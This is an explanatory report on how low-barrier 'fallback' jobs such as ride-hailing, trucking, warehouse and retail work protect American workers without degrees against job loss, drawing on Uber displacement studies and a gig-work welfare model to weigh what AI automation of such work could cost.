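# Fallback Jobs and AI: What Workers Without Degrees Lose When Low-Barrier Work Is Automated

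## What makes a job a fallback, and how does it act as insurance?

A fallback occupation is one that people enter after losing, or failing to find, the work they would prefer. In the United States, driving for a ride-hailing app, hauling freight, filling warehouse orders, guarding buildings and serving food are all fallbacks, mostly for adults without a four-year college degree, though laid-off professionals turn to them too. Because so many people could do these jobs at short notice, the jobs protect earnings roughly as insurance does, even for people who never take such a job. Companies are now using AI to automate some of the same work, especially driving. Most economic research on fallback jobs uses American data.

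After a layoff, Shawn Carnes, a publicist in Nashville, was making about $4,000 a month driving riders by October 2026 and was thinking of making that the main job, according to Money Talks News' *They Make People Feel Less Vulnerable* (2026). That would come to $48,000 a year, a little under the roughly $51,000 a full-time worker earns at the national median wage. Few publicists could find and start another publicist's job as quickly as they could start driving. In Massachusetts, an applicant must first pass the ride-hailing company's own check of criminal and driving history. The state then runs a second check, which it usually completes in three to five days, according to the Massachusetts TNC Division's *Rideshare driver eligibility requirements* (a TNC, or transportation network company, is a ride-hailing firm).

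### Five tests

Carnes had a car, a license and a record that passed the check. Five questions determine whether a job can serve many people in the same position.

1. Speed and cost: can a newcomer be earning within days or weeks, without paying much for training, licenses or equipment?
2. Education: can someone without a degree get in?
3. Age and record: is the job open to people in their fifties and sixties, and to people with criminal convictions?
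4. Place: does the work exist in most towns, or only in some regions?
5. Room: can the occupation take in many newcomers at once?

A job that meets the criteria for speed, cost and education is a low-barrier job, but a good fallback must meet the other criteria too. The figures below are for May 2025 and come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026).

| Occupation | Employees (millions) | Median hourly pay |
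|---|---|---|
| Heavy truck drivers | 2.06 | $28.19 |
| Light truck (delivery) drivers | 0.98 | $21.57 |
| Taxi drivers | 0.04 | $20.24 |
| Freight, stock and material laborers | 2.95 | $19.35 |
| Security guards | 1.28 | $18.28 |
| Stockers and order fillers | 2.83 | $17.95 |
| Shuttle drivers and chauffeurs | 0.25 | $17.93 |
| Retail salespersons | 3.90 | $17.03 |
| Cashiers | 3.09 | $15.81 |
| Fast food and counter workers | 3.85 | $15.00 |
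| All occupations | 155.50 | $24.51 |

The ten occupations add up to about 21.2 million jobs, nearly 14 percent of the total. That overstates how many people use them as a fallback, since many cashiers and truckers wanted the job they have. But the table also omits some fallback work, because the survey excludes the self-employed and so misses most ride-hailing and app-based delivery drivers, who work as independent contractors.

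Heavy trucking is the only occupation of the ten that pays more than the national median, and it is also the slowest to enter. Drivers need a commercial driver's license (CDL), the US license for heavy trucks and buses. Many attend a truck-driving school first, and a community college program lasts three to six months, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Heavy and Tractor-trailer Truck Drivers*. New drivers then normally spend several weeks driving with an experienced mentor. Federal rules also require a physical exam every two years and random drug and alcohol tests, and they exclude people with some medical conditions, including high blood pressure and epilepsy. These medical limits shut out a fair number of older workers who might want the job. Drivers can lose their license if they are convicted of drunk driving or a felony involving a motor vehicle. Long-haul drivers may spend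 days or weeks away from home, which rules out the work for many parents.

Trucking does far better on location and number of openings. The bureau projects about 237,600 openings a year through 2034, many of them to replace drivers who retire or change occupation. Driving jobs in general are also common in rural states. The Center for Global Policy Solutions' *Stick Shift* (2017) reported that, from 2010 to 2014, drivers of all kinds made up 2.9 percent of American workers but 3.7 percent in Mississippi and 3.6 percent in Wyoming. Of those drivers, 93.2 percent had no bachelor's degree.

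Ride-hailing is easier to enter than trucking. "The barriers to entry are so low, it's really unprecedented," the economist Paul Oyer told LAist, a Los Angeles news outlet. Jordan Nickerson, a finance professor who has studied Uber's effect on laid-off workers, pointed out in *New Study Finds Gig Work May Serve as a Social Safety Net* that Uber can add a driver at almost no cost. The company therefore doesn't have to limit how many drivers it takes on. But drivers need a four-door vehicle with registration and insurance papers, and at least a year of driving in the United States, according to Uber's *Requirements to sign up as a driver*. The company also sets minimum ages, 25 in California and Pennsylvania and 23 in Florida and Ohio, but lists no maximum, so the age rule excludes only younger workers. A criminal record matters more in ride-hailing than in some other low-barrier work. Virginia's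 Department of Motor Vehicles, for example, bars anyone with a violent felony conviction from driving for ride-hailing companies.

Ride-hailing can always take another driver, but that driver's income isn't guaranteed. If a thousand new drivers sign up in a city where the number of riders stays the same, more drivers split the same fares.

Package companies employ van drivers, who usually have a high school diploma, while delivery apps sign up contractors who use their own cars. Tom Ritter, a workforce specialist at a nonprofit in Syracuse, New York, was already delivering for Instacart and Walmart's Spark platform when he lost his day job. He told the San Mateo Daily Journal that the deliveries helped with the bills but brought in an "extra couple hundred dollars a month", far less than Carnes's $4,000.

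Warehouse laborers need no formal credential, but a shift of lifting and walking is harder for a 60-year-old with a bad back than for a 25-year-old. Large warehouses also cluster around cities, ports and highway junctions. Security work is easier on the body, but most states require guards to register or get a license, and a criminal record can keep someone from doing either.

Shops and restaurants come closest to passing every test. They exist in nearly every town, they require neither a license nor a car, and the three retail and fast food occupations in the table employ 10.8 million people. But they pay the least, and they don't always have room for more workers. A driver can start work by switching on an app, whereas a cashier has to find a manager with a vacancy, and managers stop hiring in the months when the most people are looking for work.

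None of these occupations meets every criterion for a fallback, so the protection comes from having a range of them. Someone with epilepsy cannot drive a heavy truck but may be able to stock shelves. A 22-year-old Californian is too young to drive for Uber but old enough to work as a cashier. Automating one of these jobs therefore does the most harm to people who could enter only that one, because they have no other fallback.

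### Fallback, gateway and career occupations

Some low-barrier jobs are stepping stones to better ones. In testimony to the US Senate's committee on health, education, labor and pensions, Heck used the name "gateway" for jobs that share skills with many better-paid ones. Workers build those skills in a gateway job, and having held it gives later employers a reason to believe they have them. A fallback job need not lead anywhere. It is useful because it is available when a worker loses another job, even though the worker may leave a year later with nothing new to put on a résumé. AI can close off gateway jobs too, but that reduces workers' chances of moving up, not their protection when they lose a job.

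A career occupation is one that people train for and then stay in, because their pay depends on expertise that others lack. Some career occupations don't require a degree. Electricians, for example, learn the trade through long apprenticeships, so a laid-off office worker cannot become one within a month.

The same job can be a career for one person and a fallback for another. An owner-operator with twenty years on the road has a career in trucking, while a machinist who gets a commercial driver's license after the plant closes is falling back on it. Technology can also turn a whole occupation from a career into a fallback. London's cab drivers used to be paid for having memorized the city's streets and alleys. Satellite navigation then gave any driver with a phone much the same knowledge, which made driving a much better fallback but hurt the career cabbies. Their earnings fell by about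 10 percent when Uber entered the market, according to the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025).

### Premium and payout

A fallback occupation acts as insurance by providing income after a worker loses a better job. For an office clerk who earned the national median of $24.51 an hour, filling warehouse orders at the median wage for that job would replace 73 percent of the old hourly pay, and fast food work would replace 61 percent. The shortfall resembles the deductible on a car policy.

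The premium for this insurance is low pay, which has the same cause as the protection. The National Academies compare crossing guards with air traffic controllers, who both make split-second decisions to keep people from being hit. Most controllers could step in as crossing guards tomorrow, but crossing guards could not step in as controllers. In May 2025 the median controller earned $71.19 an hour and the median crossing guard or flagger $18.32. The guard's wage stays low because many people could do the work, and those same people could turn to it in an emergency. If a fallback occupation began to pay much better, it would soon attract schooling requirements, licenses or long queues of applicants, and workers could no longer fall back on it.

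Fallback jobs differ in one way from ordinary insurance, where the person covered pays the premium. The people who spend their working lives in low-barrier jobs bear the burden of this protection, while a clerk who never takes such a job is covered for free.

A clerk who knows that the worst likely outcome is a job at $15 an hour, rather than no pay, can get by with a smaller emergency fund, join a firm that might fail, or turn down a bad offer and keep looking. Economists call the best alternative to a worker's present job or job offer the outside option, and a better one has value even if the worker never uses it. Estimating that value takes a good deal of modeling. Some people already have a second job to fall back on. In a 2026 ZipRecruiter survey of 3,000 people, 35 percent of US workers had a side job or more than one job, as Money Talks News reported.

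How much workers need this insurance depends on what other resources they have. *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 26.5 million of the 37.1 million American workers whose jobs are most exposed to AI are in occupations with a high average capacity to manage a change of job. Most of that group are unlikely to need warehouse work as a last resort, but it may be the only protection for people with no savings and few transferable skills.

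The wage a fallback job provides is also less secure than an insurance payout. Following the economist William Baumol, the National Academies explain that the wage in a job nearly anyone can do depends mainly on those workers' other options, and that it tends to rise with the rest of the economy only while the work still needs people. When a machine takes over one low-barrier job, the people it replaces apply for the others, which weakens those jobs as fallbacks too. If a common shock hits many workers at once, they all need fallback jobs at the same time, and there is no reserve fund to draw on.

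### The public programs beside it

Unemployment insurance is the main public program for people who lose a job. States run it under federal rules, and it pays people who lost work through no fault of their own, earned enough beforehand and are looking for a new job. Most states pay for up to 26 weeks, and several pay for fewer. The payments can be small. Between 2011 and 2017, state caps ranged from $235 to $679 a week, according to the Foster School of Business' *When the Gig Economy Becomes a Safety Net*.

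Forty hours of fast food work at today's median wage pays $600 before tax, well over the lowest of those caps, and unlike unemployment benefits, the pay does not run out after 26 weeks. That helps explain why Fos, Hamdi and colleagues (2021) found in *Gig Labor* that laid-off workers with access to Uber were less likely to apply for unemployment benefits. The difference in duration matters most to people whose earnings stay down for years. On Marketplace's *The case for wage insurance to offset future job disruption* (2024), Chris Farrell said unemployment insurance was not enough, because workers caught in mass layoffs suffer substantial earnings losses as well as longer spells without work. Independent contractors generally have no claim to unemployment insurance, as The Week's *America's social safety net is failing workers in the 'gig economy'* notes, so a ride-hailing driver who loses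 that work usually has no further cover.

Trade Adjustment Assistance is a much narrower federal program for people who lost jobs to foreign trade. It pays for retraining and extends income support beyond unemployment insurance, but only after the Department of Labor certifies that imports, or a move of production abroad, contributed to the layoffs. It has never covered workers who lost their jobs to automation. Congress let the authority to certify new groups of workers lapse in July 2022.

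## Do people who lose their jobs actually turn to this work?

Losing a job can lower a worker's earnings long after unemployment benefits run out, and fallback jobs have to make up that loss. Economists measure it by comparing the pay of displaced workers, who lost a job because the employer closed, shrank or abolished the position, with that of similar workers who kept theirs. The standard American studies found large losses that persisted for years among people with long service, as the Boston Fed economist Osborne Jackson explains in *Job Displacement and Sectoral Mobility* (2021). The losses were generally larger for people whose next job was in a different industry, probably in part because they could no longer use skills such as running a printing press. But a lower-paid job in a new industry may still have been the best one available, since some of these workers would otherwise have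 had no job.

### What a layoff costs

Between January 2023 and December 2025, 3.3 million Americans lost jobs they had held for at least three years, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026). That was 746,000 more than in the previous survey, which covered 2021 to 2023. Of the 3.3 million, 66 percent had found work by January 2026, 18 percent were looking and 16 percent had left the labor force. Among those aged 25 to 54, 73 percent were back at work, compared with 57 percent of those aged 55 to 64.

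Among people who had gone from one full-time job to another, about 49 percent were earning at least as much as before, down from about 62 percent two years earlier. Even the 49 percent overstates how many recovered, because the survey compares new pay only with old pay, and someone who gets back to the same salary after two years has still fallen behind former colleagues who received raises.

The survey also gives a rough idea of how many people had to settle for less. Of the 1.94 million who were back at work after losing full-time jobs, 369,000 had a full-time job paying at least 20 percent less, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Long-tenured displaced workers who lost full-time wage and salary jobs*. Another 197,000 were working part time, and 152,000 were self-employed or working unpaid in a family business. Together these groups make up 37 percent of those back at work.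 Not all of them were in fallback jobs, since some had taken a worse job in their own field. The 37 percent would also leave out people who earned more in a full-time fallback job, such as a laid-off cashier who became a trucker.

Uber drivers are self-employed, so ride-hailing can account for at most the 8 percent of these new main jobs that were self-employment. The self-employed share was 3 percent (14,000 of 440,000) among people who had lost manufacturing jobs and 14 percent among those who had lost jobs in professional and business services, though many of the self-employed in the second group were probably consultants, not drivers.

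### Who starts driving after a layoff

Household surveys are a poor way to count drivers, because people may not mention a few evenings of driving when asked about their work. Tax records capture more of this driving. In *Driving the Gig Economy* (2024, revised November 2025), Abraham, Haltiwanger and colleagues linked the tax returns of every American sole proprietor without employees to the wage records that employers file with state unemployment insurance offices. For each year from 2010 to 2016, they could see who had earned money from a taxi, limousine or ride-hailing service and whether that person also had a wage.

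The researchers counted workers as displaced if they had left an employer that cut at least 50 jobs, and at least 30 percent of its workforce, in a single quarter of that year. They then compared areas that already had Uber with areas it had not yet reached. By their count, Uber entered two metropolitan areas in 2011, seven in 2012, ten in 2013 and 51 in 2014. If layoffs pushed more people into driving in the areas that already had Uber, Uber was probably the reason. Because the company went to the largest cities first, the researchers also adjusted for fixed differences between places and for recent job growth in each.

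Before Uber arrived, few displaced workers became taxi drivers. One year after it arrived, displacement raised the chance of starting to drive for work by 23 percent of the average entry rate, and four years after, by 79 percent. For other kinds of self-employment, the increases were 17 and 29 percent. Displaced workers were therefore drawn to driving in particular, not just to self-employment in general.

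The 79 percent figure is less certain than the 23 percent figure because the researchers assumed that the effect grew by the same amount each year, and by 2016 Uber had operated for four years in only nine metropolitan areas. They tested a more flexible version of their general results on entry, which mostly held up, but they did not include displacement in that test.

Both percentages are also relative to a very small entry rate. In 2015 about 480,000 sole proprietors reported income from this kind of driving, out of roughly 260 million Americans aged 14 and over. Even if all of them had started that year, the entry rate would have been under 0.2 percent, and 79 percent of that is about 1.5 extra drivers for every thousand displaced workers. Uber also attracted people who had not lost a job, raising entry by about 65 percent of the average rate for each year it had operated in a typical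 city. Even with that effect added, probably fewer than one in a hundred displaced workers started driving in a given year. The records leave out anyone who took in less than $1,000 a year, so they miss people who tried driving for a week or two.

Uber raised entry less in New York City because becoming a driver was harder there. Ride-hailing drivers had to take a 24-hour course and pass an exam, a drug test and a medical exam, and their cars needed commercial licenses. Each year of Uber raised entry by about 53 percent of the average rate in New York, compared with 78 percent in other cities that limited the number of taxis. In the more flexible version of the model, the effect in New York had disappeared by the fourth year.

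### How much the driving pays

The average person who started driving in 2016 took in $10,460, deducted $8,360 in expenses, and netted $2,110 for the year. People who had started in 2011, before Uber reached most cities, netted $7,190. New drivers also differed from the old taxi workforce. Between 2013 and 2016, women's share of new drivers rose from 15 to 25 percent, and the share born in the United States rose from 31 to 58 percent.

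The $2,110 understates how much driving can help someone in the first months after a layoff. Many new drivers worked only part of the year. The standard mileage deduction is also generous, and it covers wear on the car as well as fuel. A laid-off worker who already owns a car doesn't pay for the wear until later, so the cash in hand is larger than the taxable profit. That cash can cover the rent, though some of it will eventually be needed to repair or replace the car.

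In 2016, 75 percent of new drivers also had wage income, up from 52 percent in 2013. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that many people drove to top up or smooth their pay, which fits earlier research. But the records are annual, so someone laid off in May who started driving in June would look the same as a teacher who drove on Saturdays. The 75 percent therefore includes an unknown number of people who were using Uber as a fallback.

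The economist Andrew Garin reports in *Is gig work transforming the labor market?* (2024) that most people who work through platforms make less than $2,500 a year from them, much of which goes on gas and car maintenance. Platform work was the main source of income for only about a quarter of these people, and many of those worked part time. Garin also found that platform work outside driving and delivery remained extremely rare. The app-based fallback therefore consists almost entirely of driving, so robotaxis threaten most of it at once.

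The number of people doing this work has grown a great deal since the Uber studies. Garin, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Platform Gig Work, 2012-2023*, counted the tax forms that more than 90 labor platforms issued to workers. About 5.6 million people received one for 2023, three times as many as in 2019. Some of the increase may be due to differences in reporting rules. After 2016, several large platforms stopped reporting drivers who took in less than $20,000, which removed nearly a million people a year from the count. A ride-hailing driver left out for that reason would have been counted again after switching to a delivery company, since most of those report anyone paid $600 or more.

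The pandemic also showed what happens to fallback work when millions of people need it at once. Chicago had about 60 percent fewer ride-hailing drivers in 2020 than in 2019, and still had about 20 percent fewer in 2024. Demand for rides fell just as layoffs surged, so ride-hailing failed as a fallback when people needed it most. Food and grocery delivery boomed in the same months, and the growth in tax forms came almost entirely from the type that delivery companies use. A laid-off worker with a car could therefore still earn money by delivering. A recession that cut spending on both rides and takeout would leave these workers with less to fall back on.

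### Debts, benefits and missed payments

If driving helps people get through a layoff, the effect should be visible in their finances. Fos and colleagues used data from the credit bureau Equifax, which handles unemployment claims for many employers. The data included the date of and reason for each job separation, as well as the worker's benefits, debts and late payments. The published version of their study covers roughly a quarter of all US job separations from 2011 to 2017, according to the Foster School of Business.

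Uber did not tell them who its drivers were, so they relied on one of its rules, that a driver's car must be less than 15 years old. The owner of a 14-year-old car and the owner of a 16-year-old car probably have similar incomes, but only one of them could drive for Uber. This allowed a triple-difference design, which makes three comparisons in turn:

1. How did a worker's finances change after the layoff?
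2. Was that change different in places where Uber had already launched?
3. Was the difference larger for people whose cars were new enough to qualify?

The third comparison, between owners of newer and older cars, is the most important. A stronger economy should help both groups, so it wouldn't explain why owners of newer cars coped better with losing their jobs, even if Uber entered stronger cities first. Another cause could explain the result only if it arrived at about the same time as Uber and helped owners of newer cars more than owners of older ones, but only after they lost their jobs. Fos and colleagues found no effects in the period before Uber arrived, and the mix of people losing their jobs did not change around the time of its arrival.

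After a layoff, workers with access to Uber carried about $689 less debt than similar workers without it. They were about 3.3 percent less likely to collect unemployment benefits, and their rate of missed payments was about 4.9 percent lower. The effects were strongest in states with the lowest benefits. They also held for people in richer neighborhoods and those back in regular employment within a year, which suggests that many used Uber to get by between jobs rather than as a new occupation. MIT Sloan reported that an earlier version of the study found the strongest effects where unemployment had risen most. That is encouraging if Uber is to serve as insurance against job loss, although the whole study period fell within a national recovery.

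The sizes of these effects are much less certain than their direction. The estimated fall in missed payments was 2.9 percent in that earlier version, 3.8 percent in another from 2021, and 4.9 percent in the published one. The $689 reduction in debt is even harder to explain. It is an average over everyone who could have driven, including those who never did. If one in ten of them drove, each driver would have ended up with about $6,900 less debt, which is possible. But the tax records suggest that only one in a hundred did, which would mean an impossibly large reduction of about $69,000 each.

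Part of the gap may come from people who were already driving before the layoff and drove more afterward, because the tax data would not count them as new entrants. The data also leave out people who took in less than $1,000, but they could hardly have avoided thousands of dollars in debt by driving. The debt estimate may also be too high. Jordan Nickerson, who co-wrote the study, told the business school that without Uber's own records "we can't properly gauge the magnitude".

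Another worry is that driving helps workers at first but lowers their income later. In a 2019 study, the economist Emilie Jackson used annual tax filings to follow people who had received unemployment benefits. According to Fos and colleagues, she found that access to gig work raised income in the first year, but two to four years after the layoff income was below the level she would have expected. She concluded that some people had stayed in gig work instead of returning to a conventional job.

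This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that many people used Uber as a bridge. Someone can pay the bills on time this year and still earn less in three years than a neighbor who kept looking. The two studies also cover different people. Everyone in Jackson's study was receiving benefits, while Fos and colleagues included laid-off workers who never claimed them. If some drivers preferred to set their own hours, that flexibility offsets part of their lower income. But a worker who drives 50 hours a week has little time left for interviews, and the resulting loss of earnings appears only after the period that most studies of Uber and layoffs cover. Estimates of the value of gig work, such as the welfare model built by the economist Kisan Choi, need to account for that later loss.

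### The drivers who were already there

Uber opened driving to displaced workers at the expense of some people who already did it for a living. This is an earlier case of a new technology affecting a fallback job, although Uber brought in more drivers and a robotaxi company needs none. Abraham and colleagues followed people who had been driving in both 2009 and 2010, before Uber reached their cities. They split these drivers into two groups of about equal size, by whether they had earned more or less than $12,000 from driving in 2010.

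The results depended on local taxi rules. Many large cities, including Chicago and Los Angeles, capped the number of taxis, while others, such as Phoenix and Minneapolis, did not. The table gives the estimates for places Uber had entered four years earlier, compared with places it had not yet reached.

| Effect on existing drivers | No cap on taxis | Cap on taxis | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
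| Yearly chance that a low earner quits driving | 6.6 points higher | about 4.4 points higher | about 1.3 points higher |
| Annual driving income of low earners who stayed | about $600 lower | no loss | somewhat higher |
| Annual driving income of high earners who stayed | about $1,200 lower | about $400 lower | somewhat higher |

High earners in cities without a cap lost the equivalent of almost 7 percent of their 2010 earnings, but they were no more likely to quit than before. The losses might have been worse if drivers hadn't worked more. Judging from the expenses they claimed, existing drivers in these cities drove about 80 more miles a week, though the researchers consider that estimate only suggestive.

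Drivers did better in cities with a cap, even though Uber ended their protection from competition, possibly because these cities had too few taxis to begin with and cheap, plentiful rides brought in many new customers. New York's strict rules for newcomers also protected its drivers. But those rules kept out workers displaced elsewhere who might have wanted the work, so a city that regulates driving has to choose, to some extent, between the people who depend on the job now and those who may need it later.

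The low earners who quit driving are the closest parallel to people who could lose driving work to AI. Uber raised low earners' chance of leaving driving, and it raised their chance of leaving work altogether by only somewhat less. Some of them may have retired. Still, many of the drivers Uber pushed out appear not to have found another job, even in years when employment was growing.

### Trucking, warehouses and shops

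The Uber studies are a poor guide to trucking. New York's 24-hour course weakened Uber's effect on entry, so a commercial driver's license, which can take months, should keep out a larger share of displaced workers. But those who get in could gain much more. The median heavy truck driver's hourly wage comes to about $58,600 a year at full-time hours, while the average new Uber driver netted $2,110 in 2016.

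For jobs outside the gig economy, the best evidence in the displacement surveys is on changes of industry. In a sample of 8,212 displaced workers from 1996 to 2019, Osborne Jackson found that 37 percent were working in their old industry when surveyed and 30 percent in a different one. Nearly all of the rest were unemployed. Workers who found new jobs tended to move from manufacturing and mining to services and public administration, which fits the idea that people from closed factories move into service jobs. But a change of industry is only a rough indicator of a change in the kind of work someone does. An accountant who moves from a bank to a hospital has changed industry, while a machinist who becomes a security guard at another factory may not have.

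The timing doesn't suggest that people quickly fall back on work in another industry. Nearly three quarters of those who returned to their old industry spent little or no time out of work, compared with fewer than half of those who changed industry. More education also made changing industry easier, so the workers who most needed a job in another industry had more trouble getting one. Some of the delay may be by choice, since people often look for their old kind of work first and turn to something else only when they don't find it.

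Better data on trucking and warehouses should be possible. The Census Bureau's Job-to-Job Flows statistics use the same state wage records as the Uber study and count moves between industries, but they don't separate people who were laid off from people who quit. Abraham and colleagues identified displaced workers by looking for sudden cuts at their employers. The same method could show which company truckers and warehouse staff had been laid off from earlier jobs, and it could follow independent truckers through their tax returns.

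The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics tracks what happens to people who lose jobs in the industries where others look for fallback work. Of long-serving employees displaced from restaurants, bars and hotels between 2023 and 2025, 55 percent had found another job by January 2026 and 37 percent had left the labor force. Among those displaced from transportation and warehousing, 61 percent were back at work. The share for retail was 69 percent, slightly above the average for all displaced workers. These are estimates from small samples, and the survey found little difference in reemployment between broad occupational groups.

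## How much is the option worth, and to whom?

Fallback work such as driving for Uber or stacking shelves has value to people who might need it as well as to those who do it. Most people who lose a job never do such work, so the earnings of those who do are a poor measure of its value. Economists express this value as a consumption-equivalent gain, the permanent percentage rise in spending that would make a person as well off as having the option does.

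### A worked example

Suppose a worker earns $50,000 a year and has a 6 percent chance of losing the job in any year. That risk is realistic. In *Essays on Self-employment, the Gig Economy, and Labor Market Policy*, Choi (2025) analyzed Federal Reserve surveys from 2016 to 2019 and found that 5.7 percent of the American labor force had lost a job in the past year. In a year when the worker loses the job, they make $30,000 if they have a fallback, a little less than full-time fast food pay at today's median wage. Without a fallback, they have $15,000, the equivalent of 26 weeks of unemployment benefits at $577 a week.

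The example assumes logarithmic utility, which means that a given percentage change in income matters equally at every income level. An extra $1,000 is then worth twice as much to someone living on $25,000 as to someone living on $50,000. The worker's expected well-being is

0.94 × ln(50,000) + 0.06 × ln(income after losing the job).

The first term is the same with or without a fallback, so the difference is 0.06 × ln(30,000 / 15,000), or 0.0416. Converted from logarithms, this means a worker without the fallback would have to spend 4.2 percent more every year, good or bad, to be equally well off. In a year with the job, that is about $2,100.

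Part of this value comes from higher average income, which the fallback raises by 1.9 percent, from $47,900 to $48,800. The remaining 2.3 percent or so is protection, because the extra money arrives only in the year when the worker is poorest.

Small changes to the example move the answer a long way.

| Change to the example | Value of the fallback |
|---|---|
| None | 4.2% |
| The yearly chance of job loss is 12% | 8.7% |
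| The worker also spends $10,000 of savings in a bad year | 2.9% |
| Income without the fallback is $25,000 | 1.1% |
| The job loss lasts three months, and the worker spreads the year's income evenly | 0.5% |

Doubling the risk of losing the main job roughly doubles the value of a fallback, so a fallback is worth most when AI threatens the main job too. If the risk rose from 6 to 12 percent and the fallback survived, the worker would lose the equivalent of 3.0 percent of spending. If the fallback disappeared and the risk stayed at 6 percent, the loss would be 4.1 percent. If both happened, the loss would be 10.8 percent, much more than the sum of the separate losses.

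The example ignores everything people like about the work except the pay. In *The Value of Flexible Work*, Chen, Chevalier and colleagues (2017) estimated that Uber drivers gained more than twice as much from driving when they chose their hours as they would have under a less flexible arrangement at the same pay. They also estimated that drivers would cut their hours by more than two thirds if they had to work a fixed schedule. For a laid-off parent who can drive only while the children are at school, a warehouse job with the same hourly wage may not be a fallback.

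### A model with savings, job search and benefits

The example also treats a job loss as a single bad year, but most people would look for work, use up savings and collect benefits during that time. Kisan Choi built a model of the American economy that includes all three, then compared versions with and without gig work.

The people in the model differ in productivity and savings. At any moment, each is in a wage job, in traditional self-employment such as a small business, in gig work, or unemployed with or without benefits. They decide how much to spend and save, knowing that their productivity may change and that they may lose their job. They can't buy private insurance against either risk, and they can borrow only up to a limit.

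About 3.4 percent of wage workers lose their jobs each month. They first receive unemployment benefits that replace 45 percent of the average wage for someone with their productivity, up to a cap. These benefits last about 26 weeks on average, after which people receive social assistance worth about 5 percent of a wage. Unemployed people find wage jobs at a rate of 45 percent a month. Gig workers search a tenth as intensively, because gig work takes up time they could spend looking.

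An unemployed person can take up gig work about once a week, which is roughly how long a ride-hailing company needs for background and vehicle checks. At that point the person compares the lifetime well-being to be expected from doing gig work, W(gig), with that from staying unemployed, W(unemployed). The opening is worth

max{W(gig) − W(unemployed), 0}.

The value of having a fallback job available can never be negative, because anyone who prefers to keep searching can ignore the opening. The option also raises the well-being of people in wage jobs, who know they may need it later.

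Median pay for gig work in the model is 45 percent of median pay for wage jobs. Choi set the other gig parameters so that 5.7 percent of the labor force would rely on gig work, matching the share who told the Federal Reserve that it was their main source of income. The definition of gig work is broad, including house cleaning and child care as well as driving, so Choi warns that the model may overstate what the platforms added.

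Firms post vacancies until the expected profit from filling one just covers the cost of posting it. If hiring becomes less profitable, they post fewer. The table shows the long-run outcomes in the two versions.

| Outcome | Without gig work | With gig work |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 5.0% | 4.2% |
| Share of labor force in wage jobs | 84.4% | 80.8% |
| Share in traditional self-employment | 10.6% | 9.3% |
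| Share in gig work | 0% | 5.7% |
| Vacancies (index) | 100 | 92.6 |
| Average wage (index) | 100 | 102.7 |
| Output per worker (index) | 100 | 99.2 |
| Savings and other assets (index) | 100 | 99.0 |

Gig work raises welfare by an average of 0.33 percent of consumption. Two thirds of that, 0.22 points, comes from the insurance itself, which Choi isolated by holding wages, interest rates and the chance of finding a job at their old levels. The government also pays out less in unemployment benefits, and the resulting lower taxes add 0.11 points. Lower interest rates add a little, and changes in wages and hiring take a little away.

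The gain is largest, at 0.52 percent, for low-skilled unemployed people who don't qualify for benefits. It averages 0.25 percent for the most productive third of workers. People in the poorest third by wealth gain 0.39 percent, and those in the richest third gain 0.26 percent. But the very poorest do less gig work than people slightly better off, probably because they can't afford a car.

### Why the model's gain is so small

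Choi's 0.33 percent is less than a tenth of the 4.2 percent in the worked example, mostly because gig work in Choi's model competes with unemployment benefits. Before gig work arrives, 5.0 percent of people in the model are unemployed, and most of them (3.7 percent) receive benefits that replace about as much of a wage as gig work pays. Gig work adds little for them until the benefits run out, whereas the fallback job in the worked example doubles the income of everyone who loses a job.

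Unemployment in the model is also short. At a job-finding rate of 45 percent a month, it lasts a little over two months on average, which a household with modest savings can get through. People in the model lose jobs more often than the once in 17 years that a 6 percent yearly risk would imply, but several short gaps are easier to cover than one long one. Their productivity does not fall while they are unemployed, so they return to about the same pay, whereas long-serving displaced workers in the United States often earn less for years.

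Choi's model therefore fits a 30-year-old between similar jobs better than a 58-year-old machinist whose plant has closed. The worked example may be closer to the machinist's situation, or may even understate it, since the shortfall can last much longer than a year.

The two figures also measure different things. The worked example compares having a fallback with having none, while Choi adds gig work to an economy where people can already start a small business or take a low-paid wage job, including one in a shop or a warehouse. The 0.33 percent is therefore the value of one more fallback. Losing several at once would hurt workers more than the sum of such figures suggests, because each loss would make the remaining fallbacks more important.

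### What gig work costs in the model

Of the 5.7 percent of the labor force in gig work, only 0.8 points correspond to lower unemployment, while 1.3 correspond to a decline in traditional self-employment and 3.6 to a decline in wage jobs. Output per worker falls by 0.8 percent because more people are doing less productive work.

Choi also simulated a recession in which productivity drops by 5 percent and then returns to normal over several quarters. With gig work available, unemployment rises less, but wage employment takes longer to recover because some people stay in gig work and hardly search for wage jobs. This matches Emilie Jackson's finding that access to gig work raised the incomes of people on unemployment benefits at first and lowered them later.

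These costs depend partly on how Choi modeled layoffs. In the main version, jobs end at random. In an alternative version, firms can also pay to dismiss their least productive workers. Vacancies then fall by less, and the overall welfare gain is larger.

### Higher pay for people who stay put

A better outside option can also raise the pay of people who never leave their jobs. In Choi's model, workers and firms split the gain from reaching a deal, with 72 percent going to the worker and 28 percent to the firm. In the simplest version of this rule, known as Nash bargaining, each extra dollar the worker could get elsewhere adds 28 cents to the wage. Gig work has a weaker effect in the full model, because someone without a job also has benefits and the prospect of another wage job.

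In the model, the average wage rises by 2.7 percent and the median by 7.0 percent. Many less productive workers move into gig work, which raises the average among those who remain, so a typical worker does not necessarily get a 7 percent raise. Firms also respond to the higher wages by posting fewer vacancies. Together, the changes in wages and hiring lower welfare by 0.03 percent, so bargaining helps people who keep their jobs about as much as it hurts people looking for one.

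Real companies respond to outside options too, and some of the best evidence comes from Uber. In experiments first described in *Monopsony and the Gender Wage Gap* (Caldwell and Oehlsen 2018), the company offered randomly chosen male and female drivers raises of different sizes. *Outside Options and Labor Supply* (Caldwell and Oehlsen 2026) combined these offers with a natural experiment that varied whether drivers had access to a competing platform. Access to a single competitor nearly doubled the elasticity of labor supply to Uber, meaning the percentage by which drivers increased their hours there when its pay rose by 1 percent.

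When drivers respond strongly to pay, a company that pays too little loses more of their time. Economists summarize this with the markdown, the share of the value of an extra hour's work that the worker does not receive. A profit-maximizing company sets the markdown at 1/(1 + e), where e is the elasticity. For Uber drivers, the implied markdown was 68 percent without a competitor and about 50 percent with one. If an extra hour of driving were worth $30 to the company, the driver would get $9.60 without a competitor and about $15 with one.

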